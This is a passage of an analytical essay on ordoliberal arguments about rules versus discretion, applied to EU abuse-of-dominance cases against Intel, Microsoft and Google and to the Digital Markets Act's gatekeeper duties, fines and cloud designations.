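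Berghahn and Young (2013), in *Reflections on Werner Bonefeld's 'Freedom and the Strong State'*, object that Bonefeld treats the Freiburg ideas about state authority as if they had survived 1945 unchanged. Köhler and Nientiedt, in *Was Walter Eucken a proponent of authoritarian liberalism?*, accept that Eucken and Schmitt described the entanglement of state and economy in similar terms, but deny that Eucken rejected democratic decision-making. The timing matters for Eucken, who made his remark in the last full year of the Weimar Republic, when no government could find a majority in parliament. Timing is a weaker defence of Röpke, who in a book from the late 1950s still wanted a "revolt of the elite" to counter the revolt of the masses.

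Thomas Biebricher, another political theorist, raises a practical difficulty in *The Political Theory of Neoliberalism* (2018). If interest groups control the state as thoroughly as ordoliberals believe, it is unclear who could introduce the new rules over the groups' resistance. Ordoliberals have to hope for unusually independent leaders, or for experts whom politicians will obey.

The economist Gerhard Wegner, in *Liberale Ordnungspolitik im demokratischen Diskurs*, is much more sympathetic to markets than Bonefeld, but he also criticizes the founders' treatment of democracy. Eucken justified his rules with a theory about what makes a country rich, and the justification did not depend on whether citizens agreed with the theory. Wegner replies that citizens of a democracy are entitled to choose more redistribution and less competition, even if they end up poorer. An economist may tell them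 they are making a mistake but has no more authority than anyone else in the debate.

Vanberg and the American economist James Buchanan tried to solve this problem by basing the rules on consent. They distinguish between choosing rules and acting under them. A cement maker will never agree that it should pay a fine for joining a cartel. But it sells only cement and buys coal, machines, lorries and insurance. Before anyone knows which cartels will form, it has good reason to accept a law against all of them, because it gains more from competition among its suppliers than it loses from competition in cement. The same is true of workers, who produce in one industry and consume the products of hundreds. Vanberg thinks economists should offer this kind of advice to citizens, who are free to reject it.

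Wegner doubts that citizens will prefer the general ban, because they must first believe that competition makes most people better off in the long run, and even economists have disagreed about that. When European law opened telephone, gas, electricity, rail and postal services to competition in the 1990s, voters were sceptical, although most had no jobs in these industries to protect. They came to support the reforms after they had benefited. Wegner thinks liberals would contradict themselves by having governments impose such reforms and wait for approval, because liberals believe that people should make their own laws.

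Wegner does not expect democracies to abandon markets. Voters turned against the interventionist policies of the 1970s when unemployment and inflation rose, even though they had not embraced ordoliberal principles. He concludes that democracies learn by trial and error and should treat their rules as provisional. He even defends some discretion for administrators, because they can correct a mistake without waiting for parliament to change the law, though he thinks this works best where courts and the public watch officials closely.

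Vanberg gives citizens a reason to consent but does not show that they have consented. This objection matters most for rules that voters cannot easily change, such as those in an international treaty. It is weaker against an ordinary statute, because voters have more say over a rule that their parliament passed and can repeal than over an official who decides each case. But a rule that parliament can easily repeal gives companies less of the constancy that Eucken wanted.

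### How much the rules settle

The economists Dieter Schmidtchen and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker call the freedom to compete an "empty formula". One firm's freedom usually limits another's. When a shoe manufacturer fixes the price at which shops may resell its shoes, it uses its freedom of contract but takes away the shops' freedom to undercut each other. A patent encourages competition in research but prevents competition from copies. Appealing to freedom doesn't settle who should win in either case, so von Weizsäcker would ask which arrangement is better for consumers.

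Vanberg answers that a judge does not have to solve this problem. Patent law already determines who may copy what, and within that law the freedom to compete has a definite meaning. He concedes that von Weizsäcker is right about lawmakers, who need another criterion when they write patent law. Vanberg would have them use the common interests of citizens.

This reply works better for patents than for broad standards. A patent has an expiry date, but a law against "abuse" or "unfair" terms does not list everything it covers. Vanberg accepts that officials need economics to interpret such words, and objects only when they permit or forbid conduct because of its predicted effect on welfare. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an official deciding whether a rebate is abusive will want to know whether it drives competitors out of the market, which requires predicting its effects.

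Lawmakers can replace a broad word with a list of forbidden practices, as Kerber's approach suggests. Martin Hellwig, an economist in the same debate, thinks this only reduces the problem, because nobody can anticipate every circumstance that will matter. Companies may also invent practices that fall just outside the list. Court decisions gradually make a broad word more precise, but the first company to try something new still has to guess how it applies. Ordoliberals can claim that their rules leave officials less discretion than case-by-case approval would, but not that they eliminate it.

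### Rare and irreversible harm

Hayek and Vanberg defend rules because rules work better on average. A rule will sometimes produce a bad result, but people who lose on one occasion gain on others, and lawmakers can improve the rule as they learn. This defence assumes that society can recover from its mistakes. The founders of ordoliberalism wrote about cartels, inflation and mass unemployment, which did terrible damage that countries recovered from. They hardly considered harm that is both rare and irreversible.

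With such harm, counting mistakes is misleading. Suppose companies want to sell 100 new products. Ninety-nine are safe and worth 10 each to society, while one would cause a disaster that costs 10,000, and nobody knows which one. The government can allow them all, ban them all, or have an examiner review each. The examiner is overcautious and rejects 30 per cent of the safe products, but she has a 95 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one.

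| Policy | Gain from safe products | Expected loss from the dangerous product | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow all | 990 | 10,000 | −9,010 |
| Ban all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examine each | 693 | 500 | 193 |

Allowing everything leads to only one mistake, while the examiner makes about 30. Her results are still far better, because her mistakes do little harm.

An ordoliberal might allow all the products and rely on liability to make companies careful. This works only if someone can pay for the harm. Mestmäcker points out that before the 2008 crisis banks traded securities based on doubtful American mortgages, and that often no issuer was liable for the risk. Avenir Suisse adds that many banks had far too little capital and that governments rescued them. It blames this on a failure to follow Eucken's liability principle, not on the principle itself. That is a reasonable defence for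 banks, since a general rule can require them to hold more capital, but no company could hold enough to pay for a global epidemic.

Ordoliberals have other rules to offer. Eucken accepted limits on firms that harm outsiders, and Mestmäcker wants a special framework for banks because of the risks they create for everyone else. In the example, the government could publish a safety test and ban any product that fails it. If the test is as accurate as the examiner, the rule does as well as she does and gives companies less opportunity to lobby. The examiner has an advantage only if nobody can write down in advance what to test for and she can recognise the danger anyway. Even then, society would do better to ban all 100 products if her chance of catching the dangerous one were below about 93 per cent.

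## Abuse of dominance cases against technology companies in the EU

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. The ban has applied since 1958 in almost the same words, and it covers every industry. It gives four examples of abuse: unfair prices or terms, holding back production at customers' expense, treating similar customers differently, and making customers take products they did not ask for. The list is not complete, so the European Commission, which enforces the ban alongside national authorities, can find that conduct was abusive even if nobody had a name for that kind of abuse at the time. Few framework rules are as general or as long-lasting as Article 102, but officials and judges decide most of its meaning after the conduct has taken place.

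### How a case proceeds

The Commission normally begins by defining the market, meaning the products that customers treat as alternatives to one another. A common test is whether customers would switch if the price rose by 5 or 10 per cent. This makes the market look wider than it is if the company has already raised its price as far as customers will tolerate, because a further increase would drive them even to poor substitutes. A free search engine has no price to raise, so the Commission may look at how many people use it and how much.

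The next step is to decide whether the company is dominant, meaning that it can largely ignore its competitors and customers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a company that holds at least half the market for a sustained period is dominant unless circumstances are exceptional, while one with less than 40 per cent usually is not. The Commission also considers barriers to entry, which include patents, economies of scale, exclusive data and licensing requirements. If a government required AI developers to hold a licence and few obtained one, the Commission would find it easier to show that a licensed developer was dominant.

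EU law allows a company to be dominant and to drive competitors out of business by making something better or cheaper. A dominant company commits an abuse if it departs from what lawyers call competition on the merits and its conduct is capable of keeping competitors out or holding them back. The Commission does not have to prove that any competitor left the market, that consumers paid more or that the company intended harm.

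The company can reply that its conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim or made products better or cheaper. For the second defence, it must prove the benefits and show that consumers receive a fair share of them, that it could not have achieved them in a less harmful way, and that effective competition survives.

If the defence fails, the Commission orders the company to stop and may fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can also make the company sell part of its business, but only if no order about its conduct would be as effective and less burdensome. The Commission doesn't need a court's permission to do this. A company that disagrees has to challenge the decision in the General Court, which can review the facts and recalculate the fine. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The company normally has to obey the order in the meantime.

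### Whether Article 102 is an ordoliberal rule

David Gerber, an American law professor, argued in *Law and Competition in Twentieth Century Europe* (1998) that the ordoliberals strongly influenced the EU's ban on abuse of dominance. Hans von der Groeben, who helped write the 1956 report that formed the basis for the treaty negotiations, was close to them and later became the first competition commissioner. Peter Behrens, a German lawyer, argues that the Court of Justice came to define abuse as a departure from performance competition, an idea from the Freiburg School. The Commission's guidelines still describe competition on the merits as normal competition "on the basis of the performance of economic operators".

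In *Searching for the Long-Lost Soul of Article 82EC* (2009), which uses the article's previous number, Pinar Akman finds little ordoliberal influence in the drafting records. She argues that the negotiators cared mostly about efficiency and about large companies exploiting their customers. The treaty's four examples of abuse fit her reading, since a customer or supplier can be the victim in each. If she is right, the drafters were not thinking about the exclusion of competitors, which is the subject of nearly every case against a technology company.

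The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Akman's evidence is about the treaty's drafting and much of Behrens's is about later rulings. In a 1973 case involving the packaging company Continental Can, the Court of Justice held that Article 102 also covers practices that harm consumers indirectly by damaging the structure of competition. That ruling did more than the treaty's wording to make the article a law about excluding competitors.

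Farrand (2023), in *The ordoliberal internet?*, argues more cautiously that ordoliberal ideas, along with other ideas, made some EU internet policies seem natural to officials and others unthinkable. He does not think that the EU is explicitly ordoliberal or that well-placed people built its legal order to an ordoliberal plan. His argument is plausible but hard to test, since almost any market-friendly policy would fit it. Whoever is right, much of the content of a short, general rule came from people who had not written it.

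### The effects test and the Intel case

In 1983, in a case against the tyre maker Michelin, the Court of Justice said that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair competition. Such a company may have to avoid practices that are legal for companies that are not dominant. The Court had already been strict about exclusivity in 1979, when it condemned the vitamin maker Hoffmann-La Roche for rewarding customers who bought all or most of their vitamins from it. The Court did not calculate whether competitors could have matched the offer.

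Economists objected that such rulings could punish companies for low prices. In 2009 the European Commission adopted guidance on which cases it would pursue. Its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* describes the guidance as promoting an effects-based approach. For pricing, the guidance relied on a test of whether a competitor as efficient as the dominant company could survive.

To apply the test to a loyalty rebate, suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. A dominant supplier charges €100 for each and takes 10 per cent off the whole order if the computer maker buys nothing elsewhere. The computer maker needs at least 80 of the supplier's chips because its own customers insist on them, so a competitor can sell it at most 20. Buying all 100 from the supplier costs €9,000, while buying 80 without the rebate costs €8,000. The competitor can therefore charge no more than €1,000 for its 20 chips,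 or €50 each. If each chip costs €60 to make, even an equally efficient competitor loses money.

If 40 chips were open to competition instead of 20, the competitor could charge up to €75 each and make a profit, so the same rebate would pass the test. Nobody can directly observe how many chips are open to competition, so the Commission has to estimate the number from company documents and testimony.

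The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, mainly for rebates of this kind. It considered them illegal in themselves but also ran the test. In September 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that if a company offers evidence that its rebates could not exclude competitors, the Commission must examine it. In January 2022 the General Court found mistakes in the Commission's calculations, including its estimate of how much of Dell's demand a competitor could have won, and cancelled the whole fine. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in October 2024. In 2023 the Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million for another part of the case, Intel's payments to computer makers to delay or restrict products that used a competitor's chips.

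Intel won because the Commission failed to prove that the rebates were harmful, so they may still have been. The case supports Vanberg's warning that, under the effects-based approach, a company must guess what an economist will later predict. Intel would have had to know what share of Dell's purchases was open to competition, and experts were still arguing about that more than a decade later. Under a flat ban, though, Intel would have paid €1.06 billion for rebates that may have done no damage.

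The Commission softened the 2009 guidance in March 2023 and published draft guidelines to replace it in August 2024. It adopted the final version on 3 September 2026 and withdrew the old guidance. How much it now has to prove depends on the type of conduct.

| Conduct by a dominant company | What the Commission has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Conduct with no economic purpose except to restrict competition | That the conduct is of this kind |
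| Exclusive dealing, including rebates for buying all or most from one supplier | That the company did it. The Commission then presumes harm, and the company may offer evidence against this |
| Selling below cost and many other pricing practices | Usually, that an equally efficient competitor could not match the price without a loss |
| Tying, or supplying one product only together with another | That the products are separate, that customers have no choice and that competitors may suffer |
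| Refusing to share something the company developed only for its own use | That competitors cannot do without it and that refusal could end all effective competition from them |
| Favouring its own products | That the particular conduct departs from competition on the merits and could exclude competitors |

The Commission explains that it needs less evidence about the individual case when a type of conduct is more likely to be harmful. This is similar to Vanberg's argument for per se rules, except that the company may try to prove that its own conduct is harmless.

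Law firms that advise large companies expect tougher enforcement. Paul Weiss' *The EU's New Roadmap for Exclusionary Abuses* predicts faster cases with less analysis of effects, and Freshfields argues that the Commission emphasised the rulings that help it and neglected those that constrain it. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102* (2024), by the American think tank ITIF, objects that the draft guidelines separate liability from harm to competition and consumers. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta's *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses* (2024) endorses the draft's aim of greater legal certainty. Abbott's *Competing Too Well* (2026) welcomes having a single text but argues that it still leaves the Commission wide discretion to decide when hard competition becomes illegal.

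Abbott's complaint is the most relevant to the choice between rules and discretion. The Commission may depart from its own guidelines if it gives reasons, and the courts may disagree with the guidelines. Between 2009 and 2026 the Commission adopted an approach to enforcement, revised it and then replaced it. The text of Article 102 stayed the same throughout, so a company that relied on the text alone would have missed these changes.

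### Tying at Microsoft and Google

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for withholding technical information that other companies needed to make their server software work properly with Windows computers, and for supplying Windows only together with its own Media Player. Nearly every new computer therefore came with Microsoft's player, which gave music and film companies a reason to use its format and made competing players less attractive. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the decision in September 2007, and Microsoft did not appeal.

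The Android case applied a similar theory to phones. According to PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense*, from 2011 Google let manufacturers have its Play Store only if they also installed Google Search, and from 2012 they had to install its Chrome browser too. Manufacturers that wanted these apps had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with some manufacturers and network operators that agreed not to install a competing search service on any device in a given range.

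Google pointed out that anyone could download another search app. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union replied that few people do, because most users keep what comes with the phone. Google also argued that the Commission should have tested whether its contracts could exclude an equally efficient competitor. The Court held on 2 July 2026 that an authority does not always have to run this test. In a market where a search engine improves as more people use it, restrictive contracts may prevent an equally efficient competitor from ever appearing.

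The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in the Android case in 2018. The General Court reduced this to €4.125 billion in 2022 after annulling the finding about revenue sharing across whole ranges of devices, because it found four errors in the Commission's efficiency analysis of those contracts and a breach of Google's right to defend itself. In both Intel and Android, the Commission thus lost where it had relied on a detailed calculation. The parts of Android that it won did not involve one. These results give an authority reason to prefer broad theories of harm, which are harder for companies to refute and to foresee.

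### Companies that favour their own services

The Google Shopping case was more novel. Google displayed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box with pictures, while its ranking formula pushed competing comparison sites far down the results. The Commission found that Google had used its dominance in search to take over a second market, and fined it €2.42 billion in June 2017.

Google argued that the case was about a refusal to share its search page, which would have required the Commission to prove that competitors could not do without the page. The courts disagreed and treated self-preferencing as a separate kind of abuse. Google lost its final appeal in September 2024 (The New Daily, *Google loses final EU appeal in $4 billion antitrust shopping case*, 2024). Even now, no general rule forbids a dominant company to favour its own products. A lawyer advising Google in 2010 could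 have warned of a risk but could not have found a ruling that settled the matter.

The case also depended on who was competition commissioner. Between 2012 and 2014, Joaquín Almunia negotiated changes with Google that would have closed the investigation without a fine. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges in April 2015 under the same law and on mostly the same facts.

Google owns the main tool that websites use to sell advertising space, tools that advertisers use to buy it, and AdX, the exchange on which the two sides trade. The European Commission's September decision, *Google* (2025), followed complaints from the European Publishers Council, the advertising company Equativ and others. The Commission found that Google's tools had favoured AdX, for example by giving it the value of the best competing bid in advance. It fined Google €2.95 billion, and Google has appealed.

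An older advertising case is also still open. In 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion for contracts that restricted websites from showing search advertisements supplied by its competitors. The General Court annulled the decision in September 2024. In November 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to send the case back for another ruling (Stan, 2026, *Google’s €1.49B AdSense fine wrongly scrapped, says adviser*). An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges. Kokott thought the General Court had wrongly insisted on checking the contracts one by one, though she would reduce the fine in any event (Rijo, 2026, *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*). She and the General Court thus disagreed about how to judge the same contracts under the same rule.

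### What the decisions changed

The Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without Media Player but let it charge the same price as for the full version. Customers therefore had no reason to choose the reduced version, and hardly anyone did. The order to share technical information had more effect. At the end of 2007 the developers of Samba, free software that connects other systems to Windows networks, obtained the documentation they needed. The Commission imposed further penalties totaling more than €1 billion because Microsoft did not comply until October 2007.

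The Commission measured the effects of Google's conduct in the Shopping case more thoroughly than anyone has measured the effects of its order. It found that visits to Google's comparison service had risen 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany since the abuse began, and that some competitors had suddenly lost 85 per cent or more of their visitors from Google. After the decision, Google let competing services bid for places in its shopping box. According to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*, the company has told a tribunal that it no longer puts them at a disadvantage. But the European Commission's *Alphabet* (July 2026) finds that Google Search still ranks Google's own comparison service more favourably. That finding was made under the Digital Markets Act, a newer law that gives the largest platforms a list of duties. The two laws use different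 tests, so Google could be complying with one and breaching the other, but the dispute over the same search page continues nine years after the fine.

After the Android decision, Google began showing European users a menu of search engines, and until 2021 competitors had to bid for places on it. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared this remedy with similar ones in Russia and Turkey. Google's share fell only slightly in Europe and considerably more in Russia, where Yandex was already a popular alternative. A menu can help a competitor that is already strong, but it cannot create one where years of exclusion may have prevented rivals from growing.

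In the advertising case against Google, the Commission has considered a more drastic remedy, the sale of part of Google's services. It had named a sale as the only solution, according to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026). But a year after the fine, Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not ordered a sale, because it had first asked Google to propose a remedy.

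An American judge, Leonie Brinkema, dealt with much the same conduct in September 2026 and called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed". Instead, she ruled that Google must make its tools work with those of competitors, give websites their data and stop favouring its own exchange (Kirkwood 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). An internal monitor will track whether Google complies.

Küsters and Oakes argue from ordoliberal theory for more break-ups and more per se rules against the technology giants. A sale has one clear advantage over Brinkema's approach, because a separate owner of the exchange would gain nothing by favouring Google's tools, whereas someone has to check Google's conduct for as long as it owns both. But no general rule determines which parts of a company to sell or to whom. Officials must use a great deal of judgement once to choose and carry out a sale, and somewhat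 less judgement, but for many years, under an order about conduct.

### How long the cases take

Times in the table run from the day the Commission opened formal proceedings, except for Microsoft, where they run from Sun Microsystems' complaint in December 1998. The AdSense case concerns Google's contracts with websites.

| Case | Started | Time to decision | Time to final judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
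| Microsoft | December 1998 | 5 years 3 months | 8 years 9 months |
| Intel | July 2007 | 1 year 10 months | 17 years 3 months |
| Google Shopping | November 2010 | 6 years 7 months | 13 years 9 months |
| Google Android | April 2015 | 3 years 3 months | 11 years 2 months |
| Google AdSense | July 2016 | 2 years 8 months | Still in court |
| Google advertising technology | June 2021 | 4 years 2 months | Still in court |

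The time to a decision matters more to competitors, because the company must normally change its conduct then. Google had 90 days to do so in the Android case. Others who want to know what the law is have more interest in how long the final judgment takes.

Suppose the Commission had opened a case about ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released it. At the speed of the Android case, it would have reached a decision in March 2026, and the courts would finish in February 2034. At the speed of Google Shopping, the decision would come in mid-2029 and the final judgment in September 2036. AI developers replace their models within months, so even the faster decision would concern a model that customers had stopped using.

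The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a high market share is weaker evidence of dominance in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles, because the share may soon disappear. A share that stays high for years is better evidence, but competitors may give up while officials wait to see whether it lasts. In a market where products improve with use, a later order may not bring them back.

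The Commission can act faster in urgent cases by ordering interim measures. In October 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to suspend exclusivity clauses less than four months after opening a case. It had not used this power for 18 years, partly because it must show both a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Fines deter less when they come late. For a company that discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, a fine of €2.42 billion due in seven years is equivalent to one of about €1.24 billion today. The Commission partly offsets this by raising fines for abuses that last longer.

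Long cases do settle points of law for later ones. The judges in the Android case relied on the Shopping ruling, and a future case about AI assistants installed on phones could rely on both. Precedent shortens the legal argument more than the investigation, since the Commission still has to define each new market and study how people behave in it. The Commission had already won against Microsoft on tying when it opened the Android case, but still needed more than three years to reach a decision.

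## The Digital Markets Act as a set of standing rules

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, ten years after it opened the Google Shopping case. The Act sets out a published list of duties for the largest digital platforms, covering many of the practices from the Commission's abuse cases. The Commission can enforce these duties without defining a market or proving harm. The Act became law in September 2022, and the first companies had to comply in March 2024.

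### Which companies the Act covers

The Act covers ten types of "core platform services": search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising, and intermediation services such as marketplaces and app stores. A company that runs one of them becomes a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions. Because these conditions are worded as broad standards, the legislators added numerical thresholds, and a company that reaches them is presumed to meet the conditions. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains this presumption.

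| Condition | Numbers that create a presumption |
| --- | --- |
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | Turnover in the EU of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one |
| Its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
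| Its position is entrenched and durable | That many users in each of the last three financial years |

A company that reaches these numbers has two months to tell the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that the numbers are misleading in its case. Apple did this for its maps and advertising services, according to the European Commission's (2026) annual report on the Act, and neither was on the Commission's list of gatekeeper services in April 2026. The Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the list in April 2025 after Meta showed that the service had too few business users.

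In April 2026 the list contained 23 services run by seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds if an investigation finds that it still meets the three conditions. It first did so in April 2024, for the iPad's operating system.

### What gatekeepers have to do

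Articles 5, 6 and 7 contain the duties, and some are much more precise than others. Article 7 is almost as precise as a speed limit. It requires Meta to let WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger exchange messages with any competing service that asks. Meta had to start with messages between two people, then add group chats within two years of designation and calls within four. Two small companies, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected their services to WhatsApp in November 2025.

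Article 5(4) lets app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, which lawyers call steering. Suppose a music service costs €13 a month through Apple's App Store and €10 on the developer's website. Before March 2024 the developer could not mention the lower price in its app. Now it can do so and add a link, and Apple cannot charge for either. Apple may still charge for bringing the developer a new customer, but the Act doesn't set the amount, so the Commission has had to develop a test. According to *Steering in the Fog*, a 2026 paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, the fee must relate to the first acquisition of the customer, match the value of that service and take account of what the gatekeeper already earns from it.

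Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies. It also requires "fair" conditions for ranking, and a gatekeeper can make a search page unfair in many ways, including through the size of a picture or the position of a filter.

Where a duty in Article 6 leaves such questions open, the Commission can issue a specification decision that sets out how one gatekeeper must comply. In March 2025 it ordered Apple to open nine features of its devices to other companies' products, so that another maker's headphones, for example, can pair with an iPhone as easily as Apple's own. Apple has appealed. In July 2026 the Commission issued two more decisions, which set out how Google must give competing AI services access to Android and share search data with competitors (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability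 on Android* (2026)). ICLE notes that Google had offered quarterly releases of data covering more than a billion queries, while the Commission prescribed which data Google must share, how often, with whom and on what terms.

Every gatekeeper publishes a yearly compliance report and answers questions about it at a public workshop. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent if it repeats a breach, and can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. After three breaches in eight years, the Commission can order the company to sell part of its business. The Commission must review the Act every three years. It can extend some existing duties, but only the legislators can add a new type of service.

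### Why gatekeepers cannot plead efficiency

The Act has no general counterpart to the efficiency defence that Article 102 allows. Even if Google proved that its hotel listings saved travellers money, it would still break the law by ranking them above similar services.

The legislators wanted to save time, because a gatekeeper could otherwise have started a dispute like Intel's over every duty. They also had aims other than low prices, since a practice can please customers today and still make the gatekeeper impossible to challenge later. They wanted markets to be contestable, meaning that newcomers can challenge the gatekeeper, and fair, meaning that the gatekeeper does not gain a disproportionate advantage over the businesses that depend on it.

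Vanberg's argument about mistakes gives a further reason, provided that few of the cases a ban catches are harmless. It is far from certain that this holds for every practice on the list. ICLE points out that tying and self-preferencing can reduce costs or make products work better together, and that EU courts never treated either as always illegal. The legislators also had much less experience with these practices than courts have with price cartels, since many of the relevant cases concerned the same few companies.

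The Act has narrow exceptions. The Commission may suspend a duty if complying would threaten the viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU because of exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control. It may also grant exemptions for public health or public security, and a gatekeeper may take strictly necessary steps to protect its devices. None of these exceptions helps a company that argues only that customers prefer its design. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports Google's claim that removing its richer travel results had greatly reduced bookings and cost countries tourism revenue. The Commission can enforce the ranking duty without finding out whether that is true.

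### The first fines and what followed

In March 2024 the Commission opened five investigations into whether gatekeepers were complying. All five have ended.

| Company | Duty | Date of decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Let developers mention cheaper offers | April 2025 | €500 million fine |
| Meta | Do not combine personal data without consent | April 2025 | €200 million fine |
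| Apple | Make it easy to choose another browser | April 2025 | Closed after Apple changed its design |
| Google | Do not favour its own services in search | July 2026 | €460 million fine |
| Google | Let developers mention cheaper offers | July 2026 | €430 million fine |

The Apple and Meta decisions took 13 months, less than any of the Article 102 cases in the previous section. The Google decisions took 28 months, longer than the Commission took to reach its first decision against Intel. Apple and Meta have appealed, so it is not yet known whether the Act shortens the time to a final judgment.

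The fines were small for companies of this size. Apple's was about 0.14 per cent of its annual turnover, while the maximum was 10 per cent. Google's two fines together are the largest penalty on a single company under the Act (Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026)), but they come to less than half of its fine in the Shopping case. A company that earns billions from a practice might well prefer to pay the fine and delay compliance. Daily penalties are a more serious threat because they grow until the company complies.

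Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between free versions with personalised advertising and a subscription costing €10 to €13 a month. The Commission decided that people who refuse to have their data combined must get an equivalent service free of charge. Fewer than 1 per cent of users had chosen to pay. ICLE objects that the Commission took this as proof of a false choice, when it might have shown that people do not mind the advertisements.

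However, people who won't pay €10 a month to protect their data may still want to protect it if doing so costs nothing. *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) supports this explanation. More than 45 per cent of some gatekeepers' users refuse to let the company combine their data, and on some consent screens 90 per cent refuse. Since the end of January 2026, Meta has offered a free version that uses less personal data. The share of users who choose it will be better evidence of what they want than the share who bought a subscription.

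Apple changed its steering terms after the fine, but a year later the Commission was still assessing whether the new terms complied. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end both breaches, while praising its "good progress" on steering (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

### Effects on users and competitors

Competing browsers have gained from the screens on which new iPhone users choose a browser. Aloha reported 250 per cent more new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones and iPads in the EU rose by 113 per cent. The companies published these figures themselves, and both started from a small base. If a browser had 1 per cent of users, a 113 per cent rise would bring it to just over 2 per cent.

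Results elsewhere are patchier. About 40 companies use the new tools that let people move their data out of a gatekeeper's service. Several new app stores have opened on the iPhone, where Apple's used to be the only one. Apple received 102 requests to open features of its devices between May and December 2025, and its compliance report for 2026 lists solutions for 22 requests. Microsoft reported seven solutions. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released nothing in response.

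The Act also has drawbacks. Apple has delayed or withheld several features in the EU, including live translation through its earphones, and blames the risk of breaking the Act. Retail associations told the Commission that some shops lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid visits from Google after it changed its search page. In one survey, 39 per cent of respondents said simple tasks now take more steps. Apple's delays are hard to interpret because the company chooses what to withhold and strengthens its bargaining position by doing so. The retailers have no such motive, and their losses suggest that a duty meant to help one group of businesses can hurt another.

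In April 2026 the Commission concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment (European Commission, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026). Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that the Commission was assessing its own work (Howell, *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, 2026). ICLE goes further and says that nobody can test the Act properly because there is no parallel market without it. That is too pessimistic, because many of the changes apply only in the EU and researchers could compare users there with similar users elsewhere, as Decarolis and colleagues did with the Android remedy.

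### Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services

The Act listed cloud computing among its ten types of service from the start, but for three years it covered no cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure rent computing power, storage and software to other businesses. Their owners far exceed the financial thresholds, but the user threshold is hard to apply to cloud services. A bank might sign one contract with AWS and use it to serve millions of customers. Kirkwood notes, citing Bloomberg, that such contracts make individual users hard to count.

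On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations. It would use two to decide whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers even though they missed the thresholds, and the third to assess whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority helped with all three (SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within*). Amazon objected from the beginning. According to PYMNTS, an AWS representative said designation was not worth the risk of stifling invention or raising costs for European companies.

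The Commission had no numerical threshold to apply, so it weighed each service's size and market position, how much customers depended on it and how hard it was for them to leave. It consulted customers, competing providers and software companies. On 25 June 2026 it told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate both services, and on 8 December it did so.

The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons for the designation. AWS and Azure are the two largest providers in the EU and have held leading positions for nearly two decades. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail depend on them to reach consumers. Proprietary technical features make switching hard, and the two companies' large investments in AI services reinforce this dependence.

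Kirkwood puts AWS's share of the world market at 28 per cent, Azure's at 21 per cent and Google Cloud's at 14 per cent. Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud (Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

Microsoft's complaint shows how a threshold helps a company predict whether a law will cover it. If the law had set the limit at, say, 20 per cent of the market, everyone could have seen in advance why it covered Azure but not Google Cloud. Being one of the two largest providers is a reason for covering Azure, but no published rule limited coverage to the top two.

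The Commission's defence is that the thresholds measured the wrong thing for cloud computing. Legislators had included cloud services in the Act but applied a test meant for consumer services, which even the largest cloud providers could fail. Without the power to designate companies that miss the thresholds, the Commission would have had to wait for a new law. The Commission took just under 13 months, which is quick compared with Article 102 cases but far longer than the 45 working days allowed for designating a company that meets the thresholds.

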